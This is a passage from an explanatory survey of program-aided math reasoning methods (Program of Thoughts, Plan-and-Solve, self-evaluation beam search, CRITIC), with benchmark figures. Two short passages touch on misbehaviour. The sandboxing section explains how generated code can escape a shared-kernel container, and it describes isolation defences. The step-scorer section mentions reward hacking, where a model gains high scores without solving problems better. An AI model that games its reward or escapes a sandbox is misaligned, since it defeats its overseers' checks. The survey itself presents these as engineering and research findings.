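On GSM8K, both changes make PoT less accurate than chain-of-thought, as similar changes did to PAL. On FinQA, PoT keeps about three-quarters of its gain when it writes a single equation. A question about a percentage change needs only a short formula, which the model can often write in one go, so most of the gain on FinQA probably comes from running the code. GSM8K's word problems need more steps, so using a single equation lowers accuracy far more.

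### Which problems benefit

Chen and colleagues also sorted AQuA's 253 test questions by type and compared the accuracy of the two methods.

| Type of question | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 20 | 50 |
| Iteration | 40 | 65 |
| Linear equations | 62 | 72 |
| Symbolic | 56 | 66 |
| Combinatorics | 40 | 50 |
| Arithmetic | 88 | 86 |
| Probability | 40 | 38 |
| Geometry | 20 | 10 |

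The gains are on question types where SymPy and loops should help. PoT did not help with plain arithmetic, probably because the numbers in AQuA are small enough for Codex to handle in text. The largest gain, on polynomial equations, is also one of the least certain. Chen and colleagues do not list polynomials or geometry as major types, so a few questions could account for the differences in those rows.

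### What still goes wrong

Chen and colleagues read 198 PoT answers to numerical questions in TAT-QA that the scoring had marked wrong. They found value grounding errors alone in 47%, logic errors alone in 33% and both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct.

In the revenue example, two errors would give plausible but wrong answers. Swapping the figures for the two years, a value grounding error, would make the program report a fall of 5.6%. Dividing by the 2020 figure, a logic error, would make it report a rise of 5.6% instead of 5.9%.

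Chen and colleagues attributed none of the 198 failures to arithmetic, so a method that improves only the calculation, such as a more precise interpreter, would fix almost none of them. Reading the tables perfectly would fix at most 47%, because answers that also have logic errors would still be wrong. Perfect logic would fix at most a third. PoT answered 69.0% of the 1,668 questions correctly, which leaves about 500 wrong answers. More than half of those were probably on questions with other kinds of answers, which this analysis leaves out.

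Calculation errors remain common when models work without an interpreter. On FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA, Shu and colleagues found that calculation errors caused 38.8% of their basic system's mistakes. Having DeepSeek-V3 write programs removed 88% of these calculation errors. Extracting the wrong data then became the largest category, at 29.6% of the remaining errors. *FinAuditing* (2025) found a similar pattern on a benchmark built from company filings. Calculation errors typically made up 70% to 83% of models' zero-shot failures, and extraction errors about 10% to 27%.

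The share of each error type also depends on the benchmark and the model. Tang and colleagues examined 80 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave with PoT and found that only 5% to 15% were extraction errors, depending on difficulty. Their questions state everything the solution needs, which leaves less to misread. On the hard problems, 35% of the failures came from using the wrong formula and 37.5% from numerical calculation. The calculation category also includes mistakes in rounding, units and percentage formats, which an interpreter doesn't prevent if the model specifies them wrongly.

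### Running code that a model wrote

Running a program written by a model can do damage. Chen and colleagues give the example of a line that imports Python's `os` module and deletes a directory. They prevented this by blocking all imports except a fixed set of modules. This restriction works for math questions, but they warn that it could limit the method on other tasks. It also doesn't stop all harmful programs, because Python code can overwrite a file or run forever without importing anything.

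Shu and colleagues use a stricter sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Programs can use only mathematical operations, basic data structures and text processing. They cannot open files, use the network or generate and run further code, and the sandbox stops them after five seconds. If a program fails, the model receives the error message and can try to repair the program up to twice.

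Current agents often need a command line, files and internet access, so their developers isolate the whole environment instead of restricting Python. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual setup as a virtual Linux computer inside a container, which separates its files and processes from those of the host machine. But containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation for generated code, such as gVisor, which handles the program's requests in a separate layer before they reach the host's kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each group of containers a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The paper also advises using a new sandbox for each session, so that data cannot leak from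 one user to the next.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that analyzes the code, runs it in a container and checks the output before passing it on. These steps add only 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the system has to start a new container. For high-risk operations, a person has to approve the code first.

Not every tool takes these precautions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. OpenAI had put the most work into sandboxing for Codex, now the name of a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code offered a sandbox that users had to turn on, while Aider and OpenClaw ran code on the user's machine with no isolation.

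## Plan-and-Solve: planning in words compared with writing a program

Zero-shot Program of Thoughts instructs a model, without examples, to write a program. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead instructs the model to write a plan in ordinary sentences and then carry it out itself. Chen and colleagues list this method among the follow-ups to Program of Thoughts, but the model writes no code and does all the arithmetic in text. Its results therefore show how much a better plan can help without an interpreter.

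### The two prompts

The basic prompt, PS, drops the line "Let's think step by step". Instead, it tells the model to make sure it understands the question, to "devise a plan" for answering it, and then to carry out that plan one step at a time. The longer prompt, PS+, also tells the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" before it plans. It then tells the model to work out intermediate values while solving, and to pay attention to calculation and common sense.

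In one of the printed examples, 20% of a dance class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The problem is to find the percentage who take hip-hop. With PS+, the model listed the given numbers, wrote a five-step plan and followed it, calculating that 4 students take contemporary dance, which leaves 16, of whom 4 take jazz and 12 take hip-hop, or 60% of the class. The output resembles a PAL program, with the values first and named steps after them, except that the model computes every result itself.

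A second prompt then extracts the answer. It repeats the question, the instruction and the model's working, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model continues with a number.

A model that carries out its own plan can also depart from it. In another example, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, but only 9 students want fruit. The model planned to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, but it calculated 49 − 9 = 40, the correct number of extra apples. A program that followed the plan literally would have printed −40.

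### Which errors a plan can fix

Wang and colleagues designed the prompts after giving 100 GSM8K problems to text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 model used in their main experiments, and sorting its wrong answers by type.

| Prompt | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misunderstandings | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| PS | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

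Perfect arithmetic alone would fix at most 7 of the 46 chain-of-thought failures, and including every missing step could fix another 12. The other 27 are misunderstandings of the question, and PS+ had just as many. PS+ solved only seven more problems out of 100 than chain-of-thought, so the change in each error category could easily be chance. Writing a program may still fix more than 7 of the 46 failures, because it can also change how the model plans, as PAL's gains over a calculator suggest.

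The plan seems to be the most useful part of the prompt. On the full GSM8K test set, telling the model to extract the variables without asking for a plan gave 50.5% accuracy, worse than zero-shot chain-of-thought at 56.4%. Asking only for a plan gave 58.2%, and the full PS+ prompt gave 59.3%.

In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated separately how much calculation errors and planning errors lower a model's accuracy on GSM8K. Llama 2 7B got 85.5% of single calculations right, so it would get every calculation right in a three-step problem about 62% of the time (0.855³). Averaged over the lengths of the GSM8K problems, the estimate is 58.3%, but the model solved only 26.8%. When it was given plans that GPT-4 had written without any arithmetic, it solved 52.4%, close to the 58.3% estimated from its calculation accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 99.9%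 of single calculations right, rose from 77.3% to 89.2% with the plans.

In that experiment, a much stronger model supplied the plans. Teaching a weak model to write its own plans helped far less. Llama 2 7B scored 31.3% after training on both plans and solutions, compared with 28.7% after training on solutions alone.

### PS+ against zero-shot Program of Thoughts

Wang and colleagues compared the prompts on six sets of math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

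| Dataset | CoT | PoT | PS | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| AQuA | 38.9 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.7 |
| MultiArith | 83.8 | 92.2 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| AddSub | 85.3 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| SingleEq | 88.1 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 94.7 |
| Average | 70.4 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.7 |

PS+ beats PoT on five of the six datasets and by 3.2 points on average. Its 2.3-point lead on GSM8K is about 30 of 1,319 problems. Plain PS is slightly behind PoT on average. Few-shot chain-of-thought averages 77.6%, only about a point more than PS+.

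The comparison between PS+ and PoT probably involves two different models, so the margin may not reflect the prompts alone. The Plan-and-Solve paper labels every row of these results text-davinci-003. But the PoT scores on GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP and MultiArith exactly match those Chen and colleagues had already published, and the paper repeats two of them in a second table, where it attributes them to code-davinci-002, the Codex model.

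It is hard to tell which method this favors. PAL did slightly better on code-davinci-002 than on text-davinci-003, so Codex may have helped PoT. But text-davinci-003 was better at following complex instructions, which matters more when a prompt has no examples. Running both prompts on the same model would settle this.

The comparison also favors PS+ because Wang and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt on most datasets and reported the best result for each. On AddSub, a prompt asking for "a plan" scored 92.2%, while a nearly identical one asking for "a complete plan" scored 87.8%. On MultiArith, the "complete plan" version did better, with 91.8% against 88.3%. With the lowest-scoring wording for each dataset, PS+ would average 74.6%, only about a point above PoT. On a coin-flip tracking task, accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 99.6% across six wordings.

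On school problems with small numbers, an instruction to plan brought text-davinci-003 to about the level of a zero-shot program. The results do not show that planning would do as well on the financial tables where PoT had its largest gains, because none of the six datasets resembles them. Telling a model to be careful is unlikely to make it good at long division. Planning in words can also help with questions that require no computation. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, PS+ raised accuracy from 65.2% to 71.9%.

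### Planning which method to use

*Plan, Verify and Switch* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) has the model plan which method to use rather than which steps to take. In its system, XoT, GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses a chain of thought, a Python program, or a set of linear equations for a solver, then solves the problem with that method. If the answer fails a check, XoT removes that method and the model picks another.

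XoT first checks whether the code runs. The model then sees the computed values, but not the formulas behind them, and writes an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the answer violates a condition in the question. On GSM8K, 89.5% of the wrong programs passed the first check. With the assertions added, 41.0% passed, but the assertions also led XoT to reject 16.5% of the correct programs.

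Across nine datasets, XoT averaged 84.6%, compared with 79.1% for chain-of-thought and 78.6% for PoT. A majority vote of the three methods gave 82.6% and used about a fifth more tokens. At least one of the methods was right on 91.3% of the problems, so better checking could still add several points.

The planning step contributed little. Always trying equations first, then a program, then text averaged 84.3%, only 0.3 points below XoT. When the model chose once between a program and equations, without checking the answer, it scored 74.5% on GSM8K, below the 77.2% from always writing a program. Most of the gain came from checking the answer and having a different method to fall back on. With the same checks, trying PoT up to three times reached 78.4% on GSM8K, compared with 82.7% for switching methods.

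### Plans written as code

A plan can also have the form of a program without being one. Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-form Planning*, trained models to plan in pseudocode, which looks like Python but which no interpreter runs. For the dance class, such a plan might be:

```
unassigned = all students
for style in [contemporary, jazz]:
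    enrolled = given share of unassigned
    unassigned = unassigned - enrolled
answer = unassigned as a percentage of all students
```

The model then writes the solution in text, including the arithmetic. The loop makes the structure explicit, and the same format works for questions without numbers.

For this method, called CodePlan, Wen and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write pseudocode plans for two million existing question-answer pairs. They then trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to produce the plan before the answer. Mistral 7B reached 59.5% on GSM8K, compared with 54.1% after training on the same pairs without plans. Without this training, PS prompting lowered GSM8K accuracy on all three original models, from 30.2% to 22.0% for Llama 2 13B.

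Wen and colleagues also tested why pseudocode worked better than plans in words. They measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns the correct text a higher probability. Given a plan, the model predicted the answer about equally well from words (0.337) and pseudocode (0.347). The plan itself was easier to predict in pseudocode (0.237) than in words (0.351), probably because models see far more code than written plans in training. The total loss was 0.689 without a plan, 0.688 with a plan in words and 0.580 with a plan in pseudocode.

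They also trained a version that wrote programs for an interpreter to run. It did best on SVAMP, where the problems are simple, but on MATH it did worse than the models that wrote pseudocode and even those trained without plans.

### Explicit plans in newer models

The models in these experiments mostly date from 2022 to 2024, while many current models plan without being told to. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that three of these current models reached a first answer early, after a median of 8% of the reasoning text for Qwen3.6 and 21% for Gemma-4. Between 82% and 88% of their planning sentences came after that first answer, mostly to start another check of it.

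*SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explicit plan still helps, using 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. Four models answered directly, with a plan they had written and then carried out in a fresh context, or with a plan written by an expert. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was trained to reason at length, and another, Qwen2.5-Coder, answered by writing programs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

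| Model | No plan | Own plan | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3 | 23.2 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5 | 36.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3 | 41.8 | 49.1 |

Of the four models, only the one that wrote programs did better when it wrote its own plan, and it answered just seven more questions correctly. The other three lost 5 to 10 points. The setup may explain some of this loss, because the plans had to follow a rigid format and the models could not see their earlier reasoning when carrying out the plans. Even expert plans did not help the largest model, so it probably made most of its remaining errors in carrying out the steps.

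On programming tasks, too, models gain less from their own plans than from better ones. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 14 models solve 175 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench with and without a written plan. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results show what a plan adds when the model does no other thinking first. Only 6 models improved with their own plans. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 65.7% to 66.9%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 65.1% to 56.6%. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 73.0%, and the small Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6% to 50.1%.

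Such plans are useful mainly for their strategy. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Changing the numbers in a plan lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but a plausible plan with the wrong mathematical approach lowered it by 16.3. Early mistakes in a fixed plan also carry forward. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trained one part of a model to plan and another to carry out the plan. This version did worse than one that could adjust the plan along the way, especially on hard problems such as those from AIME.

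Some prompting gains may also be smaller than they look. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Plan-and-Solve raised GPT-4o's success rate on 40 tasks requiring a valid sequence of actions from 57.5% to 75.0%. Zero-shot chain-of-thought did slightly better, at 77.5%, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

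Training can change whether a model benefits from its own plans. *DCAS* (2026) describes a coding agent trained only on examples of plans, which solved 53.8% of its tasks without writing a plan first and 53.2% with one. A version also trained on examples of how the plans were carried out did benefit from planning first. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents in which good plans helped the agents resolve more issues, while poor plans led to worse results than having no plan. The analysis also found that the agents often strayed from their plans.

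## Self-evaluation guided search: scoring a program line by line as it is written

In PAL and Program of Thoughts, nothing checks a line before the model writes the next one, so a mistake can carry through the rest of the program. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, tried to catch mistakes while the model is still writing. Their method samples several versions of each line, asks the model whether each of its own versions is correct, and continues from those that score well. The model judges the lines without running the code, whereas in CRITIC (2023) it criticizes a program after running it.

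### How a line gets its score

Each line of Python counts as one step. After a line, the evaluation prompt adds a question, written as a comment, about whether the line above is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A" as its next token, so a doubtful line can get 0.4 instead of a pass or fail.

Xie and colleagues wrote five example programs by hand for the GSM8K evaluation prompt, with a verdict on each line. In one, a dog tears a quarter off a square sheet of paper, and the question asks for the area that is left. The program calculates the total and remaining areas but sets the result to the total. The verdict on that line is "incorrect" because the mistake happens there. The verdict on the next line, which returns the result, is "correct", with a note that the value is wrong.

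The score E of a program with T lines is

E = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)^λ · C(sₜ)^(1−λ)

Here sₜ is line number t, x is the prompt with the question, and ∏ₜ is the product over lines 1 to T. P is the probability the model gave the line when writing it, and C is the probability it gave "A" when judging the line. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every task, which makes each line's factor the square root of P · C.

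### Choosing which lines to keep

An eight-line program with 16 versions of each line has 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, variants, which is too many to score. Beam search therefore keeps only a fixed number k of unfinished programs, called beams. At each step, the model samples n next lines for each beam, which gives nk longer programs, and the search keeps k of those. With Codex, k was 5 and n was 16, so each step could produce 80 candidates.

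Ordinary beam search keeps the k candidates with the highest scores. Xie and colleagues instead draw k candidates at random without replacement, each with a probability proportional to e^(E/τ), where E is the candidate's score. When the temperature τ is near zero, the search almost always picks the highest-scoring candidates, and when τ is large, it picks almost evenly among all candidates. The method halves τ after each line, so the search favors high scores more strongly as the program grows.

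In one GSM8K question, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that. The answer is their combined weight, 623 pounds. Suppose k and n are both 2, and both beams start with `grace = 125`. The first continues with `four_times = 4 * grace` and has a score of 0.80 so far. The second continues with `difference = 2` and has a score of 0.70. All the scores and probabilities in this example are invented.

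| Beam | Sampled third line | P | C | √(P·C) | New E | Chance at τ = 0.5 | Chance at τ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `alex = four_times - 2` | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.504 | 35% | 68% |
| 1 | `alex = four_times + 2` | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.192 | 19% | 6% |
| 2 | `alex = 4 * grace + difference` | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.280 | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | `alex = 4 * grace - difference` | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.315 | 24% | 15% |

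The new E is the beam's old score times √(P·C). With τ near zero, the search keeps the two lines that subtract, and both are correct. If the search used P alone, the second beam would have continued with the plus sign, a logic error that leads to 627. The last two columns give each line's probability of being chosen in the first draw. For the second draw, the search removes the chosen line and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the temperature starts at 0.5 and halves after each line, it is 0.125 by the third line.

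Xie and colleagues set τ to zero to get a single program. To get many, they run the search up to ten times with some randomness and take the most common answer among the final beams. Every program's vote counts equally, whereas later work with GPT-4 Code Interpreter weights each vote by the result of checking its answer.

### Results with Codex

The table gives accuracy in percent. The columns without search show the better of PAL and Program of Thoughts where both have a result.

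| Benchmark | One program | One program, with search | Vote | Vote, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| AQuA | 54.1 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| SVAMP | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| ASDiv | 79.6 | 84.9 | – | 85.8 |
| TabMWP | 73.2 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Date | 76.2 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Object Counting | 96.7 | 96.8 | – | – |

On GSM8K, the search raised accuracy by 8.2 points with a single program and by 5.1 points with a vote over several programs. The abstract gives the second gain as 6.34%, which is the relative increase from 80.4% to 85.5%. On TabMWP, the vote did slightly better without the search.

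Self-evaluation accounts for less than half of the single-program gain on GSM8K. When Xie and colleagues ranked candidates by P alone, accuracy was 77.1%, already 5.1 points above PAL. The search probably found better programs because PAL's greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable one. Ranking by C alone gave 74.5%, so the model's judgement was a worse guide on its own than the probability of the code, but combining the two gave 80.2%.

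On GSM8K, accuracy rose more on problems with longer solutions, by 5.5 points on those with fewer than seven steps and by 9.8 points on those with nine or more. These gains are probably overstated, because the baseline in this breakdown averages 77.9%, below the 80.4% that PAL reached with voting. The trend still fits the idea behind the method, since an early mistake can affect more lines in a longer program.

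### What the search costs

On GSM8K, PAL uses about 300 tokens for one program and 7,400 with voting. The search uses 27,700 tokens for one program and 550,000 for many. A single searched program therefore uses almost four times as many tokens as PAL with voting and is about equally accurate, at 80.2% against 80.4%. Searching for many programs gives the best result, 85.5%, but uses 74 times as many tokens as PAL with voting.

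Xie and colleagues' token count for the search includes the extra text the model reads when it judges each line, while their count for the baselines includes only the text the model wrote. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so the difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in tokens. It would still be large, because the model writes and judges up to 80 lines at every step.

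Xie and colleagues then reduced the search to three or four beams with two samples each and compared it with voting at similar budgets. They used Llama 2 13B because Codex was no longer available. The two commonsense benchmarks at the bottom use chain-of-thought, with each sentence as a step.

| Benchmark | Vote | Tokens | Search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8 | 13,900 | 46.1 | 12,600 |
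| AQuA | 30.7 | 6,600 | 31.5 | 6,000 |
| SVAMP | 71.2 | 5,900 | 74.6 | 5,000 |
| ASDiv | 66.2 | 2,700 | 67.7 | 2,500 |
| TabMWP | 43.7 | 1,900 | 49.6 | 1,200 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0 | 2,700 | 70.6 | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4 | 1,200 | 74.0 | 1,200 |

The small search beat voting on all five sets of math problems while using fewer tokens. This result is better evidence for the method than the Codex results, where the search had a far larger budget.

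### Where the scores help little

The search can only choose among the lines that the model samples. On Object Counting, Codex solved 96.7% of the questions without the search, which added 0.1 points. Codex's samples hardly varied, so the search had few alternatives, but there was also little room for improvement. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

On commonsense questions, the search scored 0.4 points below voting with the same amount of computation, a difference that could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to short chains of reasoning. With Codex and a much larger budget, the search improved StrategyQA results by only 0.3 points on questions with fewer than four steps, but by 3.4 on those with five or more. The scores also distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones less well on StrategyQA. Correct solutions scored clearly higher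 on GSM8K, but the two groups scored almost the same on StrategyQA, where most low-scoring solutions were still right.

Even on math problems, the model can give low scores to good code. In one question, two people use 1/4 and 1/2 of a 364-yard skein of yarn. A program that computed the correct total of 273 yards got low scores, apparently because it stored the fractions under names such as `yarn_mariah`, which suggest an amount of yarn.

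The method also needs the probabilities of individual tokens. In 2023, OpenAI did not provide them for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so Xie and colleagues could not run the search on the strongest models of the time.

### Judging half a program or a whole one

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in which CodeLlama 13B wrote Python programs for GSM8K. Models struggled to judge unfinished programs in early trials, so the researchers had the model finish each candidate in several ways and gave the new line the highest score among the finished programs. They compared this tree search with re-ranking, which samples five whole programs and picks the one the judge scores highest.

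The researchers first used the known answers to simulate judges of different accuracy. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and overtook it only at about 90%. Most of the real judges were less accurate than that. Given one correct and one wrong program, CodeLlama 13B scored the correct one higher 62.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 72.1% and GPT-4 Turbo 93.8%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, tree search solved 51.0% of the problems, which was not significantly better than re-ranking, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long. The researchers left GPT-4 Turbo out of this comparison because of its cost. They ran tree search on only 100 problems, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

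Showing the judge what a program returned raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 62.2% to 70.6%. Xie and colleagues don't give their judge such results, although a simple program for a word problem can run after every line. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the code during the search. The model writes each step as a sentence with Python code, the interpreter runs all the code so far, and the search drops any step that fails. A trained model then scores the remaining steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH with this method, but the gain also reflects four rounds of further training. Running the code would not catch a logic error, such as adding 2 pounds to Alex's weight instead of subtracting them.

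### Step scorers since 2025

Most recent work replaces the model's opinion of itself with a process reward model, a model trained to score individual steps. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain why a poor scorer can make a wide search harmful. Every score contains some noise, and the more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. They estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

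n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the difference in true quality between a correct and a wrong candidate, and σ is the typical size of the noise. If the two are equal, n is between 2 and 3. For the 80 candidates in the Codex search, Δ would have to be about three times σ. The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, so it is too pessimistic for easy steps.

In their experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved problems in text, using one to four beams. When the score was the model's confidence in its own text, four beams changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. With a trained step scorer, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. Xie and colleagues did improve accuracy using the model's own probabilities, possibly because Codex was a stronger model or because probabilities are more informative for code.

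A line may also be too small a unit for longer programs. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had o4-mini write eight programs for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems and compared scorers for picking one. Accuracy was 77.1% without a scorer, 78.1% with one that treats each line as a step, 79.4% with one that scores the whole program, and 80.9% with their own, which scores each function. The last two differ by only two problems, so the order is uncertain, but scoring every line brought no clear advantage.

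DeepSeek had less success with step scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models and tree search among its failed attempts. One reason was reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without solving the problem better.

Many errors in reasoning about tables come from reading the wrong cell, and ordinary step scorers often miss them. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *TaTToo*, replaced the part of a table that a model had looked up with a random part of the same table, and a 72-billion-parameter scorer gave almost the same scores. In a program, such a mistake would be a value grounding error. Their own 8-billion-parameter scorer, which can run code to look things up in the table, did better than the larger one. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a scorer that also writes and runs code to check a step before judging it. In the training data for *SCI-PRM* (2026), a scorer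 for scientific problems, a step whose code fails to run is automatically labeled wrong, and a language model judges the steps that do run.

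## CRITIC: running a program, criticising it and rewriting it

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets a model finish and run its program, then use the output to look for mistakes and write a better version. Line-by-line scoring, by contrast, happens before the program has produced a result. CRITIC can also check factual answers with a search engine, but only its math version works on programs.

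### The loop

1. The model writes a program for the question, using a Program of Thoughts (PoT) prompt.
2. The interpreter runs the program and returns either the value of `answer` or an error message.
3. A new prompt shows the question, the program and the output, followed by "What's the problem with the above code?" The model writes a critique.
4. The model writes a new program, which goes back to step 2.

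The loop ends after four corrections, or earlier if the result stays the same through two revisions in a row. The model writes its first program with greedy decoding and the later ones with sampling, so that it doesn't keep producing the same code.

The prompt for GSM8K contains four solved examples of this process. In one, the original program is already correct but is still rewritten in a tidier form. The model therefore learns from the prompt to rewrite every program, even when it finds no errors.

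Another example shows a full round. Ann, Bill, Cate and Dale each buy a pizza cut into 4 pieces. Bill and Dale each finish half of their own pizza, while Ann and Cate each finish three quarters. How many pieces are left? With shorter variable names, the first program is:

```
pieces = 4 * 4
bill_and_dale = pieces * 0.5
ann_and_cate = pieces * 0.75
answer = pieces - bill_and_dale - ann_and_cate
```

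The interpreter returns −4.0. The critique first notes that the number of pieces left cannot be negative. It then goes through the code a few lines at a time, accepts the total of 16, and finds the logic error. Half of `pieces` is half of all four pizzas, but each person eats only from their own. The new program is:

```
ann = 4 * 0.75
bill = 4 * 0.5
cate = 4 * 0.75
dale = 4 * 0.5
answer = 4 * 4 - (ann + bill + cate + dale)
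```

This gives 16 − 10 = 6. The output of −4.0 showed that something was wrong but not what, so finding the error still required reading the code. Some wrong outputs look plausible. In a third example, a baker needs 48 pounds of flour, and the program returns a cost of $48. The critique has to identify that the program buys 4.8 ten-pound bags instead of 5.

### Results against Program of Thoughts

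Gou and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2023. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Output hidden" means the critique prompt leaves out the result of running the program, and "oracle" means the method revises only programs with wrong answers.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | PoT | 72.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| ChatGPT | CRITIC, output hidden | 77.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
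| ChatGPT | CRITIC | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| ChatGPT | CRITIC, oracle | 83.9 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | PoT | 70.1 | 84.0 | 64.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | CRITIC, output hidden | 68.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | CRITIC | 72.2 | 80.7 | 87.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | CRITIC, oracle | 77.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

With ChatGPT, CRITIC gained 5.7 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on TabMWP, but only 1.3 on SVAMP. With text-davinci-003, it lost 3.3 points on SVAMP and gained 2.1 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K gain is uncertain because another table in the paper gives CRITIC's accuracy there as 71.2% instead of 72.2%. Smaller models benefited less. On TabMWP, Llama 2 gained 16.0 points with 70 billion parameters and 4.7 with 7 billion.

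The large gains on TabMWP come mostly from rewriting, since ChatGPT kept 12.0 points of its 14.0-point gain when it could not see the program's output. The first programs may have been poor, and the extra solved examples in the critique prompt may have helped as much as the critique.

### What the interpreter adds

With the output hidden, the interpreter still runs the final program to get the answer, so the ablation measures only how much the model gains from seeing results while it revises. On GSM8K, that was 1.2 of ChatGPT's 5.7-point gain, or about 16 of 1,319 questions. For text-davinci-003 it was 3.9 points, which turned a 1.8-point loss into a 2.1-point gain. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points either way.

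Gou and colleagues sorted the 363 GSM8K questions that ChatGPT's first programs got wrong, which helps explain why the output added so little.

| Problem with the first program | Programs | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Runtime error | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Unreasonable result, such as a negative count | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| Other reasoning error | 281 | 75 | 26.7% |
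| All | 363 | 117 | 32.2% |

Only the first three kinds of error, which account for 82 programs, are visible in the output. CRITIC fixed about half of these programs and about a quarter of the other 281, which ran normally and returned a believable number.

Some of these fixes probably had little to do with the critique, because rewriting gives the model another attempt even when it has found nothing to correct. In one printed example, the dance-class problem that Wang and colleagues also used to illustrate Plan-and-Solve, ChatGPT's program took 25% of the whole class instead of 25% of the remaining students and returned 55%. In its critique, ChatGPT noted that 55 lies between 0 and 100, went through the code and declared it correct. It then wrote a new program anyway, following the pattern in the prompt, and got the right answer of 60%.

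### Knowing when to revise

Rewriting can also break a correct program. ChatGPT's first programs answered 956 questions correctly, and CRITIC made 41 of those answers wrong. It fixed 117 wrong answers, for a net gain of 76 questions.

In the oracle setting, Gou and colleagues compared each result with the known answer and had the model revise only the wrong programs. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 83.9%, which raises the gain over PoT from 5.7 to 11.4 points. The model, the critique and the rewriting are the same in both settings, so the difference of about 75 questions comes from knowing which programs need revision. The 41 spoiled answers account for more than half of these questions. The rest are probably wrong programs that the ordinary loop abandoned too early, or that it fixed and then broke again.

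The oracle works only on questions whose answers are already known. Its score is also somewhat inflated, because the model can keep guessing until it happens to be right.

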